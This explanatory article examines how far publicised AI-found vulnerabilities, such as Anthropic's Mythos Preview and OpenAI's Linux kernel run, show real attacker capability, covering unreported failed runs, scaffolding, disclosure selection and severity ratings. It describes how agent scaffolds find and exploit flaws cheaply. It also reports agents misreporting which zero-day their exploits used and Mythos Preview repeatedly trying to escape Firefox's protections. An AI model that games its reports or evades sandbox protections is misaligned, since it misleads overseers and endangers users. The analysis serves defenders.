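# Publicised AI vulnerability finds as evidence of attacker capability: selection, human work, scaffolding and target choice

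## How an AI vulnerability find is made, and what it is taken to prove

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone do what the program's rules forbid, such as reading another user's files, crashing a server or taking over a machine. Researchers have hunted for such flaws for decades, both by hand and with automatic tools. By 2026 the companies that build large language models were announcing flaws that their models had found, at first a few at a time and later hundreds. In April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced flaws found by Claude Mythos Preview, a model it held back from general release. In November its competitor OpenAI announced 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system.

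Here, a find is a previously unknown vulnerability that someone publicly credits, wholly or partly, to an AI system. Many readers treat finds as proof of what an attacker could do, reasoning that a model that found one bug for its developer would find the next one for a criminal. How far that reasoning holds depends on how the find was made.

An exploit is a program or input that uses a vulnerability to achieve something, and many vulnerabilities never get one. A zero-day is a vulnerability that nobody responsible for the software knows about yet. An N-day is a vulnerability that is public and has a fix, but still affects every machine whose owner has not installed it. Fuzzing means feeding a program millions of random inputs and watching for crashes, and it was the main automatic method of finding vulnerabilities before language models.

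A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record is a public identifier for a flaw and does not measure how dangerous the flaw is. Sultan (2026), in *Linux kernel CVEs published since 2026-07-01*, reviewed 481 kernel CVEs from a single month and judged that none was an industry-wide emergency, though a few were urgent for particular set-ups. The severity rating, usually critical, high, medium or low, is a judgement of danger, and the finder, an outside reviewer and the software's maintainers can disagree about it.

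Coordinated disclosure is the custom of telling a program's maintainers about a flaw privately and giving them time to fix it before the flaw is made public. Maintainers usually get 90 days, according to Tech Brew's *Anthropic loosens the lid on Mythos*, but OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* leaves the timeline open-ended by default.

### From target to announcement

Someone has to choose the target. OpenAI's team chose the Linux kernel because it runs Android phones, cloud servers and supercomputers, and its more than 40 million lines of code give an attacker many places to attack, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026).

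*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic then runs the model. The researchers put the program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet and give the model a paragraph that amounts to asking it to find a security flaw. The model reads code, guesses at a weakness, runs the program to check the guess, and repeats this until it writes a bug report or concludes that there is no bug. Many copies run in parallel, each on a different file, starting with the files the model has ranked most likely to hold bugs. The software that organises this is called the scaffold. OpenAI's scaffold was more elaborate. One group of agents (model copies that can use tools) picked out the roughly 7% of the kernel that matters for security and that low-privileged users can reach, and another group searched that part.

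The run produces candidates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines broadly as "every distinct crash or vulnerability hypothesis" before any sorting. Automated checks do the first sorting. A crash detector settles most cases involving memory errors, and Anthropic also has a fresh copy of the model read each report and drop bugs that are real but trivial. OpenAI's agents tried to trigger each candidate in a virtual machine, and other agents then tried to turn the promising ones into exploits that give an ordinary user root access, meaning full control. These checks can miss false claims. In an early run, the agents claimed 200 root exploits, but human reviewers found that 20 of them worked through a different zero-day from the one assigned. OpenAI then added an independent check for this.

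Human review is slower than Claude's search for bugs. Before Anthropic's researchers reported their first Firefox bug to Mozilla, the browser's maker, three of them validated it. Anthropic says that by the time they had submitted it, Claude had produced fifty more distinct crashing inputs. Anthropic now pays six outside security firms to reproduce candidate bugs, rate them and write the reports to maintainers.

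After that, the maintainers decide whether and how to fix the flaw. At some point the developer makes an announcement, which may come before the fix. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found.

The running totals that Anthropic (2026) publishes, set beside OpenAI's single run, show how the numbers change along the way.

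| Stage | Anthropic: open-source programme, November 2025 to November 2026 | OpenAI: one Linux run, October 2026, from Help Net Security |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | 2,308 |
| Confirmed | 6,009 of the 6,376 that outside firms reviewed | 1,724 that agents could reproduce |
| Exploited | no count | 1,169 root exploits, tracing back to 948 distinct flaws |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | "hundreds" so far |
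| Patched | 629 | 61 by the end of the ten-day scan and analysis |

A headline could accurately use almost any row as the number of things Anthropic's programme has "found", from 37,966 down to 629. The rows are not strict subsets of one another, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports straight to maintainers without the outside check. It warns that these may contain false positives. The firms' 94.2% confirmation rate covers only the sixth of the candidates that they reviewed. Since Anthropic gives priority to the candidates that look most serious, that rate may not hold for the rest.

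### The case for treating finds as ground truth

Developers commonly test this skill by giving a model software with a known flaw and scoring whether it can find or exploit that flaw again. Carlini and colleagues give two reasons for moving away from such tests. First, Mythos Preview "mostly saturates" their benchmarks, meaning that it scores too close to the top for the tests to measure further improvement. Second, a good score may reflect recall more than skill. When they asked the model to exploit a set of known Linux kernel vulnerabilities, in a few cases it referred to walkthroughs other people had published.

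A zero-day removes that doubt, because if nobody knew of the bug, no description of it can have been in the training data, and the model must have worked it out. The result is also easy to check, at least when it comes with an exploit, which either gives control of the machine or does not. And nobody designed the software as a puzzle with a solution. On this argument, a find comes close to capability ground truth, a direct observation of what a system can do that is reliable enough to check other estimates against. Carlini and colleagues add that the test has a practical benefit, since maintainers can fix the bugs it finds.

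The memory argument is stronger than the saturation argument, which the post's own figures support less clearly. In one internal test, the team ran its models once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source projects and graded the worst crash on a five-level scale. Mythos Preview reached the highest level, full control of the program's execution, on ten targets. That doesn't look like saturation, though nobody knows how many of the 7,000 could have yielded such a result. Another test, whatever its limits, still showed a difference between models. On flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine that Mozilla had since patched, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 had produced two in several hundred attempts.

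A confirmed bug may also not be new. Anthropic counts a candidate as a true positive if the bug is real, even if it later turns out that someone else had already reported it. A new bug doesn't imply a new idea either. Carlini and colleagues say that the exploitation techniques the model used are well understood, even where the bugs are not. They take little comfort from this because most human attackers also reuse known techniques, and they seem right on that point.

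A larger problem is that the published finds, even if all are new and real, do not show how often the model succeeds. Ten days after the Mythos announcement, Bruce Schneier and David Lie complained in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, on Schneier on Security, that the public had seen a "highlight reel". Nobody outside Anthropic knew how often the model's unfiltered output flagged sound code as vulnerable. If a model raises thousands of false alarms, skilled people still have to sort through them.

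### The inference in symbols

Write *S* for a successful attack, *a* for the attacker, *t* for the target and *b* for the budget of one attempt. Someone planning defences wants to know

P(*S* | *a*, *t*, *b*)

for the attackers they expect and the systems they run. What they can see is *K*, the number of finds that some well-equipped organisation chose to publish. Call that organisation *a*₀, its targets *t*₀ and its budget per attempt *b*₀. Let *N* be the number of attempts, *F* the event that an attempt ends in a confirmed new bug, and *D* the event that the organisation publishes it. On average,

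*K* = *N* × P(*F* | *a*₀, *t*₀, *b*₀) × P(*D* | *F*, *a*₀, *t*₀, *b*₀).

An announcement usually gives the number of published finds and little else. Ten published finds could come from 1,000 attempts with a 1% success rate and every success published, or from 40 attempts with a 50% success rate and half the successes published. The success rate is fifty times higher in the second case, but the announcement would look the same.

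Knowing *N* and the publication rate would fix this, but only for P(*F* | *a*₀, *t*₀, *b*₀), which is the probability of finding a bug. A defender needs the probability of an attack, under three different conditions. Estimating the second probability from the first requires separate evidence for the change from bug to attack and for each changed condition.

A single genuine find shows that P(*F* | *a*₀, *t*₀, *b*₀) is greater than zero. This refutes the claim that the model cannot find such bugs when the developer uses it, but it sets no useful lower limit on what a different attacker would achieve.

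### Unaided attackers and unattended models

Announcements often describe a find as autonomous, which can lead readers to confuse an unattended model with an unaided attacker. An unattended model runs with no human action after the first instruction. An unaided attacker is a person who has access to a model and ordinary tools, but no expert team, private scaffold or paid validators.

The clearest case of a model working unattended in Anthropic's account concerns FreeBSD, an operating system common on servers. Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD's network file service and wrote an exploit that lets anyone who can reach the machine over the internet take full control of it. Carlini and colleagues state that no human took part in the discovery or exploitation after the initial request. But that request came from a specialist research team that had a scaffold from earlier projects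 and a model the public could not use. The run is not direct evidence of whether a person without those advantages could have set it up.

The closest evidence on unaided attackers is an anecdote in the same post. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview in the evening to find flaws that allow remote code execution (running one's own code on someone else's machine), and woke up to a complete, working exploit. If this is typical, it matters more to defenders than the FreeBSD case. However, the post gives no count of engineers, nights or targets, and the engineers worked at a company with many people who could have told them what to ask for.

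Either property can be present without the other. Before Anthropic's post, an independent security company had shown that Claude Opus 4.6 could exploit the same FreeBSD flaw with human guidance. A test of unattended models would have counted that as a failure, yet a skilled attacker would have had a working exploit. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), an account on the blog of the Asia-Pacific internet registry, describes the opposite case. Its author built a workflow that needed manual steering in its first practical test, which was to reproduce a crash in the OpenBSD operating system. The author used the lessons from that test to improve the prompts and record-keeping, and the next investigations ran without steering. Those later runs count as unattended, but they still relied on the author's expertise, which was now built into the workflow. That expertise would help a novice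 a great deal, but only one who had a copy of the workflow.

### What else moves the count

A confound, for present purposes, is anything other than model capability that changes how many finds the public sees or how impressive they look. It inflates when it makes an attacker's capability look larger than it is, and deflates when it makes it look smaller. Six matter most, and each can work in both directions:

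- Failed runs that go unreported make a model look more reliable than it is, while a team that stops searching once it has enough to report never learns what further runs would have found.
- Disclosure rules keep unpatched finds out of sight, often the most serious ones, but they also leave the developer to pick which of the remainder to feature.
- Expert steering and checking can pass for the model's own work, and yet the shortage of experts also holds down the number of finds that reach the public.
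- A private scaffold may get results that the bare model would not, though an attacker could equally build a better scaffold than the developer's.
- Developers tend to choose open-source code in which a machine can confirm the bug, which suits the model; much of that code has also had years of auditing, which makes it a harder target than neglected software.
- A published bug may be impossible to turn into a working attack, whereas an attacker may need no new bug at all, because so many machines remain open to N-days.

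## Unreported failures: how many attempts stand behind one success

A language model rarely produces the same output twice, so it may miss a bug on one run and find it on the next. A developer can run it on the same code hundreds of times and announce only the one run that worked. The public then hears about the success without knowing how many runs it took.

### The arithmetic of repeated runs

Suppose that every run has the same chance *p* of finding the bug and that no run affects another. All *N* runs fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ, so

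P(at least one success in *N* runs) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

If each run has a 1% chance of success, 100 runs have a 63% chance of at least one success, and 300 runs have a 95% chance.

If each run succeeds with probability *p* and costs *c*, a team that keeps going until its first success will on average need 1/*p* runs and spend *c*/*p*. At $20 a run and a 1% success rate, that is $2,000, although the successful run cost only $20. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) makes a similar calculation for the two Firefox exploits that Claude Opus 4.6 produced. The several hundred attempts cost about $4,000 in total, or roughly $2,000 per exploit. Both exploits were crude and worked only in a test environment without some of the browser's defences.

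The formula can mislead when *p* differs from bug to bug. If a model has a 16% chance per run of finding each bug in one half of a set, and no chance of finding those in the other half, its average success rate is 8%. With *p* at 8%, the formula predicts that the model will almost always find a given bug within 100 runs, but it will actually find only about half of the bugs.

### Heelan's hundred runs

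In May 2025 the security researcher Sean Heelan published his failures along with his success in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*. While auditing ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network, he had found a use-after-free bug by hand. In this kind of bug, a program keeps using a piece of memory after giving it up. He then checked whether o3, a new OpenAI model at the time, could find the same bug.

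Heelan gave o3 about 3,300 lines of code, enough to understand the flaw. He told it to look for use-after-free bugs and to report nothing rather than raise a false alarm. He ran the same request 100 times. The model found the bug in 8 of the 100 runs, concluded in 66 that there was no bug, and produced 28 false positives. These figures add up to 102. Heelan counts the 8 and the 66 as runs but the 28 as "reports", so a run or two with more than one false report would explain the difference, though he doesn't say so.

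Two older models did worse on the same test. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the bug in 3 of 100 runs and Claude Sonnet 3.5 in none. Heelan reads this as a two- to threefold improvement, which may be right, but 100 runs is a small sample for rates this low. o3's 8 finds in 100 runs would fit a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 15%, and chance alone could produce the gap between o3 and Sonnet 3.7.

Heelan then gave o3 about 12,000 lines of code, covering all the commands that ksmbd handles, and ran it another 100 times. It found the known bug once. The expected number of runs per success rose from about 12 to about 100 because the model had more code to read. But Heelan noticed a report of a similar bug in the output of the other runs. This bug, which he had not known about, was in the code that logs a user off, and it became the zero-day in his title. He put the ratio of signal to noise at about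 1 to 50.

The headline "AI model finds new remote flaw in the Linux kernel" would have been accurate for this experiment, but it would have omitted that the model missed the bug in nearly every run.

### Later models

These rates are from spring 2025 and are out of date. In January 2026 Heelan described a harder test in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*. He built agents on Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, gave them a zero-day in the QuickJS JavaScript interpreter, and asked for exploits in six scenarios with different defences and goals. The agents wrote more than 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 solved four. The agents already had the bug, so these results don't directly measure how often they would find one.

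Anthropic has since tested six models on 18 Firefox flaws that Mozilla had already patched, giving each model three trials per flaw to produce a working proof of concept (an input that demonstrates the flaw). Opus 4.5 succeeded on 2 flaws, the later Opus 4.8 on 11 and Mythos Preview on 14. These counts appear to include a flaw if any of the three trials worked. If so, Mythos Preview's success rate per trial was between 26% (one success for each flaw it solved) and 78% (three successes for each). Even the lower figure is well above o3's 8%, although a patch shows the model where to look and Heelan's test did not.

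A benchmark can avoid this ambiguity by reporting an average alongside the best result. For ExploitBench, a test of exploit writing on 41 known flaws, Anthropic reports both the highest level each model reached in three trials and the mean over all trials.

The clearest rates for new crashes come from the single-run test on about 7,000 entry points described earlier. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at the two lowest severity levels, or 8.5% of runs, according to Carlini and colleagues. It achieved full control in ten runs, or about one in 700. Opus 4.6 reached the third of the five levels once and never got past it. The success rate for modest results has clearly risen, but the most serious results still take many runs.

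In *Where Do the Tokens Go?*, Lu and Chen (2026) ran four agents on the same ten tasks, each of which was to find an input that crashes a given program. They recorded each agent's total spending, including on failures, so dividing that total by the number of successes gives *c*/*p* directly.

| Agent and model | Tasks solved, of ten | Total cost | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 10 | $8.58 | $0.86 |
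| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 8 | $21.43 | $2.68 |
| EnIGMA with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5 | $21.06 | $4.21 |
| Cybench agent with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5 | $49.34 | $9.87 |

These prices are very low, but they are not the cost of finding a zero-day. Every program in the test had a known bug, the researchers told the agents where input enters the program, and each agent tried each task once. An attacker who picks a program at random may pay to search code that contains no bug to find.

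### What the OpenBSD bug cost

One of the bugs in Anthropic's Mythos announcement was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, which has a reputation for security. The flaw lets a remote attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that answers ordinary network connections. Carlini and colleagues say the run that found it cost under $50, and that this was one of about 1,000 runs, which together cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

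They warn that the $50 figure "only makes sense with full hindsight". Nobody knew before the search which run would succeed, so only the total measures the cost of searching. Someone repeating the work with $50 could pay for two or three average runs and would most likely find nothing.

The $20,000 bought the other findings as well as this bug, so it is not the cost of the bug alone. Pesoli and colleagues take "several dozen" to mean 24 to 48 and arrive at no more than $417 to $833 per finding. A searcher content with any bug can expect to pay a few hundred dollars, but one who needs a bug as serious as the best in the batch should budget for the whole search, and may need more than one search.

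The scaffold starts with the most promising files, so the first few hundred of the 1,000 runs probably had better odds of finding a flaw than the last few hundred. A second search of the same size might therefore yield less. Anthropic's search of FFmpeg, a widely used video library, took several hundred runs and about $10,000. It found several flaws that Anthropic calls important, but the researchers say the one they chose to describe is not critical and would probably be hard to exploit.

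Both totals cover running the model. Pesoli and colleagues point out that the cost of an actionable result also includes validation, removing duplicates and the maintainers' time, which Anthropic's post does not quantify. They ask developers to publish the number of runs, the cost of the failed ones, how much work went into the scaffold and the time to the first useful finding. They note that developers can publish all of this without revealing an exploit.

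### The evidential value of one success

Suppose a reader does not know whether a model is strong, with a success rate of 8% per run, or weak, with a rate of 1% (o3's two rates on the known bug). After seeing a success, the reader should multiply the odds that the model is strong by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that a strong model would produce that success divided by the probability that a weak one would.

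| What the reader learns | Probability if *p* = 8% | Probability if *p* = 1% | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only run succeeded | 8% | 1% | 8 |
| At least one of 10 runs succeeded | 57% | 9.6% | 5.9 |
| At least one of 100 runs succeeded | 99.98% | 63% | 1.6 |
| At least one of 1,000 runs succeeded | almost 100% | 99.996% | 1.00004 |

A reader who started with even odds would be 89% confident in the strong model after a success in a single run, 61% after at least one success in 100 runs, and still 50% after at least one in 1,000. If a team keeps running the model until it finds something, its success is not evidence for either model, since both would eventually succeed.

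The exact count is far more informative than an announcement that the model "found a vulnerability". If the team reports that exactly 8 of its 100 runs succeeded, the evidence favours the strong model by about 20,000 to 1. If exactly one did, it favours the weak model by about 180 to 1. The announcement would be true in both cases, and on its own would slightly favour the strong model.

The reader usually has to guess *N*. For a company that owns the model and can run thousands of copies in parallel, the bottom rows of the table are the safer guess unless the company says otherwise.

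### Targets that yield nothing

Developers can also choose which targets to report. Suppose a team searches 50 programs and has a 2% chance of finding a serious bug in each, which gives it a 64% chance of at least one success. If it finds one bug and announces it without mentioning the other 49 programs, readers may conclude that the model can break into software of that kind, even though it failed on most of the programs the team tried.

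The chance of success on a fresh target depends on the chance that the program contains a bug within the model's reach and the chance that the model finds it. Tests on programs with known bugs, such as Lu and Chen's, set the first chance to 100%, but in the real world it is unknown and may be small. Results from single projects can therefore support opposite conclusions. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* makes this point by contrasting the one low-severity bug that Mythos found in curl with the reports from Firefox and the security company Palo Alto Networks.

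One academic search shows what a full record of attempts can look like. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built *CyberGym*, a benchmark of 1,507 known vulnerabilities, and then used the same set-up to look for new ones. They ran an agent on each of 1,748 programs from the latest versions of 431 open-source projects, giving it the source code but no hint about where a bug might be. OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes important open-source software, already covered all the projects, so the easiest bugs had probably already been found.

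With GPT-4.1, the agent caused 16 crashes, from which the researchers confirmed seven distinct zero-days. With the newer GPT-5, it caused 56 crashes, and they confirmed 22. Four bugs were found with both models, so the total is 25. Those bugs were in at most 25 of the 431 projects, so at least 406 projects, or 94%, yielded no confirmed new bug.

If the agent made one attempt per program, the success rate was 0.4% with GPT-4.1 and 1.3% with GPT-5. On old versions of programs with a known bug, GPT-4.1 found that bug without a hint 3.5% of the time. The two tests differ in other ways, but some of the gap presumably comes from programs with few bugs left to find. A low success rate also raises the cost of each find. In the benchmark itself, the researchers set budgets that averaged about $2 per task with GPT-4.1. At that price, 1,748 attempts would cost about $3,500, or $500 for each of the seven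 confirmed bugs.

The paper's headline figure is 34 zero-days. Agents found nine more by accident when they tried to reproduce known bugs and crashed programs that already had the fix. (The introduction gives ten, which does not match the total.) Of the inputs behind these 759 crashes, only 35 still crashed the latest version, and removing duplicates left the nine.

The same experiment also suggests how a search can understate a model's ability. GPT-4.1 was the weaker of the two models, yet it found three bugs that GPT-5 missed. Ecologists use similar overlaps to estimate the size of animal populations. GPT-5 found four of GPT-4.1's seven bugs, so perhaps it found about four-sevenths of all the bugs the two models could find, which would put the total at about 38. This estimate is crude because the overlap is only four bugs, and it is probably too low because both models will tend to find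 the same easy bugs. Still, it suggests that the search missed at least a third of the bugs the models could have found. A developer who stops after a good result and publishes it may understate the model's ability in the same way.

### Organisations that stay silent

Even perfect records from every team that publishes would leave out the teams that don't. Suppose 20 companies each run a model 100 times, with a true success rate of 1%. There is an 81% chance that at least one of them gets three or more successes. If only that company writes a blog post, readers will see a success rate at least three times too high, even if the post gives exact numbers.

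Failed attempts probably do go unreported to some degree. Pesoli and colleagues describe a "visibility bias". Most published searches come from well-funded organisations with good reasons to report success, while failed searches, abandoned projects and large numbers of false positives mostly stay private. Outside assessments inherit this bias when they rely on what those organisations publish. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* draws partly on reports from companies in Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview. One of them, Palo Alto Networks, claimed that frontier models did the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in under three weeks. That may well be accurate for Palo Alto Networks, but judging whether it is typical would require results from the partners who had less to report.

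Academic research has the same problem. The survey *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) warns that systems that improve detection are more likely to be published than systems that do not, so the literature may make existing methods look better than they are. Researchers in many fields call this the file-drawer problem. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) argues that leaving failures unpublished used to be rational, because looking up someone else's failure took more effort than repeating it, and that language models have reversed this by making large records of failure easy to search. The argument seems to fit vulnerability research particularly well, since the scaffold can log every failed run.

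Such logs can also be useful to defenders. In their logs, Mozilla's engineers saw Mythos Preview repeatedly try to escape Firefox's protections by a route they had closed with an earlier change to the browser. A list of successful finds would have given them no evidence that the change was working.

Unreported cases can also make AI look less capable than it is, because attackers have every reason to hide their successes. Pesoli and colleagues note that some exploits never come to light and that others leave only indirect traces, such as an unusually hurried patch. If a criminal group has already used a model to find a zero-day, that find will not appear in anyone's count.

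### Can an attacker simply run the model a thousand times?

One objection is that attackers do not care about success rates, because they need only one bug and can run the model as often as a developer can. On this view, the 999 failures behind the OpenBSD find are a minor expense.

The reply is right when runs are cheap and results are easy to check. A budget of $20,000 is small beside the $5 million to $7 million that one broker reportedly offered for iPhone zero-days in 2024 (cited by Pesoli and colleagues), although that price was for a working attack and the OpenBSD bug only crashes a machine. Memory-safety bugs, which let a program read or write memory it should not, are easy to check because they tend to crash the program or set off a memory checker. This gives the attacker an oracle, an automatic test of whether a candidate is real. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026)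 says that a model can propose and verify such a flaw "at almost no cost". Heelan told a sceptical reader of his o3 post that with a way to verify results, it doesn't matter if 99% of the output is nonsense.

Without an oracle, a person has to check the false reports. Pesoli and colleagues assume that an expert takes between half an hour and two hours to check a report and charges $100 to $250 an hour, so checking each report costs $50 to $500. At Heelan's estimate of 50 false reports for every real one, the labour would cost roughly $2,500 to $25,000 per real bug, far more than running the model. An attacker skilled enough to check the reports personally would avoid this expense but would still have to spend the time.

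Repetition also fails when the model cannot do the task at all. Mythos Preview found several Linux kernel bugs that an attacker could trigger over a network, but Carlini and colleagues report that it could not exploit any of them, even after several thousand scans. If *N* independent runs all fail, the success rate is probably below about 3/*N*, because a rate that high would produce at least one success 95% of the time. For 3,000 runs the limit is 0.1%. The true rate could be just below that, in which case another few thousand runs might work, or it could be zero. Developers have little incentive to publish such failures, but without them attackers and defenders cannot tell which tasks take many attempts and which the model cannot do.

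The attacker's goal also matters. A group that will extort any victim can do what a developer does, searching many programs and using whichever one turns out to be vulnerable. A group that wants one particular company is limited to the software that company runs, most of which may yield nothing. It may also have easier options. Pesoli and colleagues observe that vulnerability research can take months and produce nothing usable, and that attackers often turn to phishing or stolen passwords instead.

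Leaving out failed attempts therefore distorts estimates of cost and reliability much more than estimates of what is possible. A defender can reasonably infer from the OpenBSD find that a group with the same model and scaffold, about $20,000 and a way to detect crashes might find a similar bug somewhere. The find gives no reason to think that the group could do it for $50, or in a program of its choice.

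## What disclosure lets the public see

Reviewers decide which candidates to check, maintainers decide what to fix first, and the developer withholds the details from the public until a fix is out or a deadline passes. These decisions determine P(*D* | *F*), the chance that a find becomes public, which is far higher for some bugs than for others.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, gives enough detail to measure this for the company's own search of open-source software. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 projects with Mythos Preview and sent bug reports to 281 of them. The model had produced 23,019 candidate bugs and rated 6,202 of them high or critical severity. The totals for the later stages come from Anthropic's dashboard of the same date and from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human*.

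| Stage, 22 May 2026 | All severities | High or critical | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 6,202 | 27% |
| Checked by people | about 1,900 | 1,752 | 92% |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 530 | 33% |
| Patched | 97 | 75 | 77% |
| Published in an advisory | 88 | 65 | 74% |

The first two rows use the model's own severity ratings. The others use a rating from the maintainer or a reviewing firm where one exists.

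Selection favoured serious bugs at two stages, review and patching. Reviewers checked 28% of the candidates that the model rated high or critical, but only about 1% of the rest. Maintainers then patched 14% of the serious bugs they received and 2% of the others. The share of serious bugs fell between these stages because Anthropic sent 1,129 reports unchecked, at the maintainers' request, and the model had rated only 175 of those high or critical. The model rated about a quarter of its finds as serious, but someone who read only the advisories would think the share was three-quarters.

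### Extrapolating from the reviewed candidates

Of the 1,752 high- or critical-rated candidates that people checked, 1,587 (90.6%) were real vulnerabilities. Reviewers judged 1,094 (62.4%) to be both real and of high or critical severity. Anthropic applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 candidates with those ratings and concluded that the model was on track to have found nearly 3,900 high or critical vulnerabilities.

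This assumes that the unchecked candidates resemble the checked ones. If *r* is the share of the other 4,450 that reviewers would also confirm as high or critical, the total is

1,094 + 4,450 × *r*.

With *r* at 62.4%, this comes to about 3,870. If Anthropic had picked the 1,752 at random, the true total would very probably be within 150 of that figure. But Echo, a software supply-chain company whose analysis Help Net Security reported, thinks it unlikely that the selection was random. If *r* were half as high, the total would be about 2,480. If *r* were zero, it would be 1,094, the only number that reviewers have confirmed.

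Newer totals ease this worry a little, at least about whether the bugs are real. In May the outside firms had confirmed 1,726 of 1,900 candidates, or 90.8%. By 2 November, according to Anthropic, they had confirmed 6,009 of 6,376, so they confirmed 4,283 of the 4,476 they checked in between, or 95.7%. If Anthropic had sent its best candidates first and then weaker ones, this rate should have fallen. But the models added about 15,000 new candidates in the same period, so Anthropic may have kept picking the best ones. Checking 400 unreviewed candidates chosen at random would show the true rate to within about five percentage points.

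The estimate of 3,900 could also be too low, because it leaves out the 16,817 candidates that the model rated medium or low. If 2% of those turned out to be high or critical, they would add more than 300.

### Severity depends on who rates it

In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that human reviewers gave exactly the same severity rating as Claude in 89% of 198 reports. The figure on Anthropic's November dashboard is 88.0% of 1,868 findings.

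Echo's review of 27 published CVEs from the same programme gave a much worse result. According to Help Net Security, Claude rated 14 of them wrongly, 13 of those too high, so exact agreement was 48%. Of the eight bugs it had called critical, one kept that rating. The sample is small, but chance alone is very unlikely to explain a gap of 40 points.

Much of the gap probably comes from who did the rating. Anthropic compared Claude's ratings with those of reviewers it had engaged, while Echo used independent scores and the ratings of the software's maintainers, who know how people deploy it. Claude rated a flaw in Temporal, a system for running business workflows, as critical because it let an attacker interfere with other users' workflows. Temporal's maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10 because the attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. Claude rated a flaw in the MinIO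 storage system as critical, while an outside firm rated it high and the maintainers rated it medium.

Patrick Garrity, who tracks vulnerabilities for the security company VulnCheck, saw the same pattern in Anthropic's data about five months into the project. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares the ratings of findings that both Claude and a maintainer had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

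The choice of findings may also raise Anthropic's agreement figure. Of the 1,587 real bugs that the model had rated high or critical, reviewers in May kept 1,094 (69%) at one of those two levels. In the November comparison, they kept 1,373 of 1,430 (96%). Selection is a simpler explanation for the increase than better ratings by Claude, though the ratings may have improved too. The comparison covers only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, and the company gives priority to those that reviewers confirm as serious. A bug that a firm downgrades to medium is therefore more likely to not yet be included. The 1,868 findings are less than a third of the 6,009 that firms have confirmed.

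The maintainers' ratings are usually the better guide to what an attacker could do, because maintainers consider what the attacker must already have. But maintainers can underrate flaws in their own code. Claude's rating was too low in one of the 27 cases, a flaw in the data tool jq. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* commits the company to accepting the maintainer's rating in most disputes.

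### From 23,019 candidates to 126 CVEs

In July, *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) compared Anthropic's 23,019 candidates with 126 published CVEs. The CVEs equal about 0.5% of the candidates, but this isn't a success rate, because Anthropic had not yet sent most of the candidates to anyone. Its dashboard labels bugs "disclosed" once maintainers have received a report, so many disclosed bugs were not yet public either.

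A real, fixed bug may also never get a CVE. Maintainers can instead publish a notice on the code-hosting site GitHub, or release the fix without one. By November, Anthropic's finds had received 230 CVE records and 503 GitHub advisories, and some finds had both. The dashboard listed only 95 of the CVE records, because the rest were still under embargo or awaiting publication. Four findings on the list had two CVE records each, so the public records do not match bugs one to one.

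Garrity's July count was higher than the number on Anthropic's own list more than three months later, probably because the two followed different rules. He had been collecting CVEs credited to Anthropic since April, while Anthropic lists only those it has matched to a finding and released.

Anthropic also lowered three of its own totals in November, after discovering that many reported findings were duplicates. Garrity had earlier found that there were 421 patched findings on the dashboard but 202 in the detailed ledger.

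Other programmes lose finds at different stages. Trail of Bits, a security firm that proposes fixes along with its bug reports, says it has reported 2,036 potential bugs across 70 open-source projects. Of these, 1,357 have been confirmed and 466 have had fixes merged, which is 23% of reports, compared with 12% in Anthropic's programme. But dozens of the entries describe malformed packets that stop the same capture function in Scapy, a network-testing tool, and another team might have reported these as a handful of bugs. Google Cloud has tens of thousands of findings from its own tool and 12 CVEs so far, according to SecurityBrief.

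Ratios of candidates to CVEs are weak evidence of which model is better, because they depend heavily on what each organisation calls a finding, how many findings it has had time to check and how the maintainers of the affected software publish fixes.

### Bugs that leave embargo first

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, outsiders could examine only the finds that maintainers had already fixed, which were under 1% of the total. Carlini and colleagues also claimed that the model had found flaws in closed-source software that could take down servers or give control of smartphones, but none had a patch, so none were public.

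Simple memory-safety bugs may leave embargo sooner than other bugs. A maintainer can often fix a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory, by adding one length check. A logic bug, in which the code breaks its own rules without any illegal memory access, can require a change to how the program decides whom to trust, and that change may break other software. Suppose a model finds 100 bugs of each kind, and maintainers fix half of the memory bugs and a tenth of the logic bugs within a month. The public will then see 50 memory bugs and 10 logic bugs, and conclude that 83% of the bugs the model finds are memory errors.

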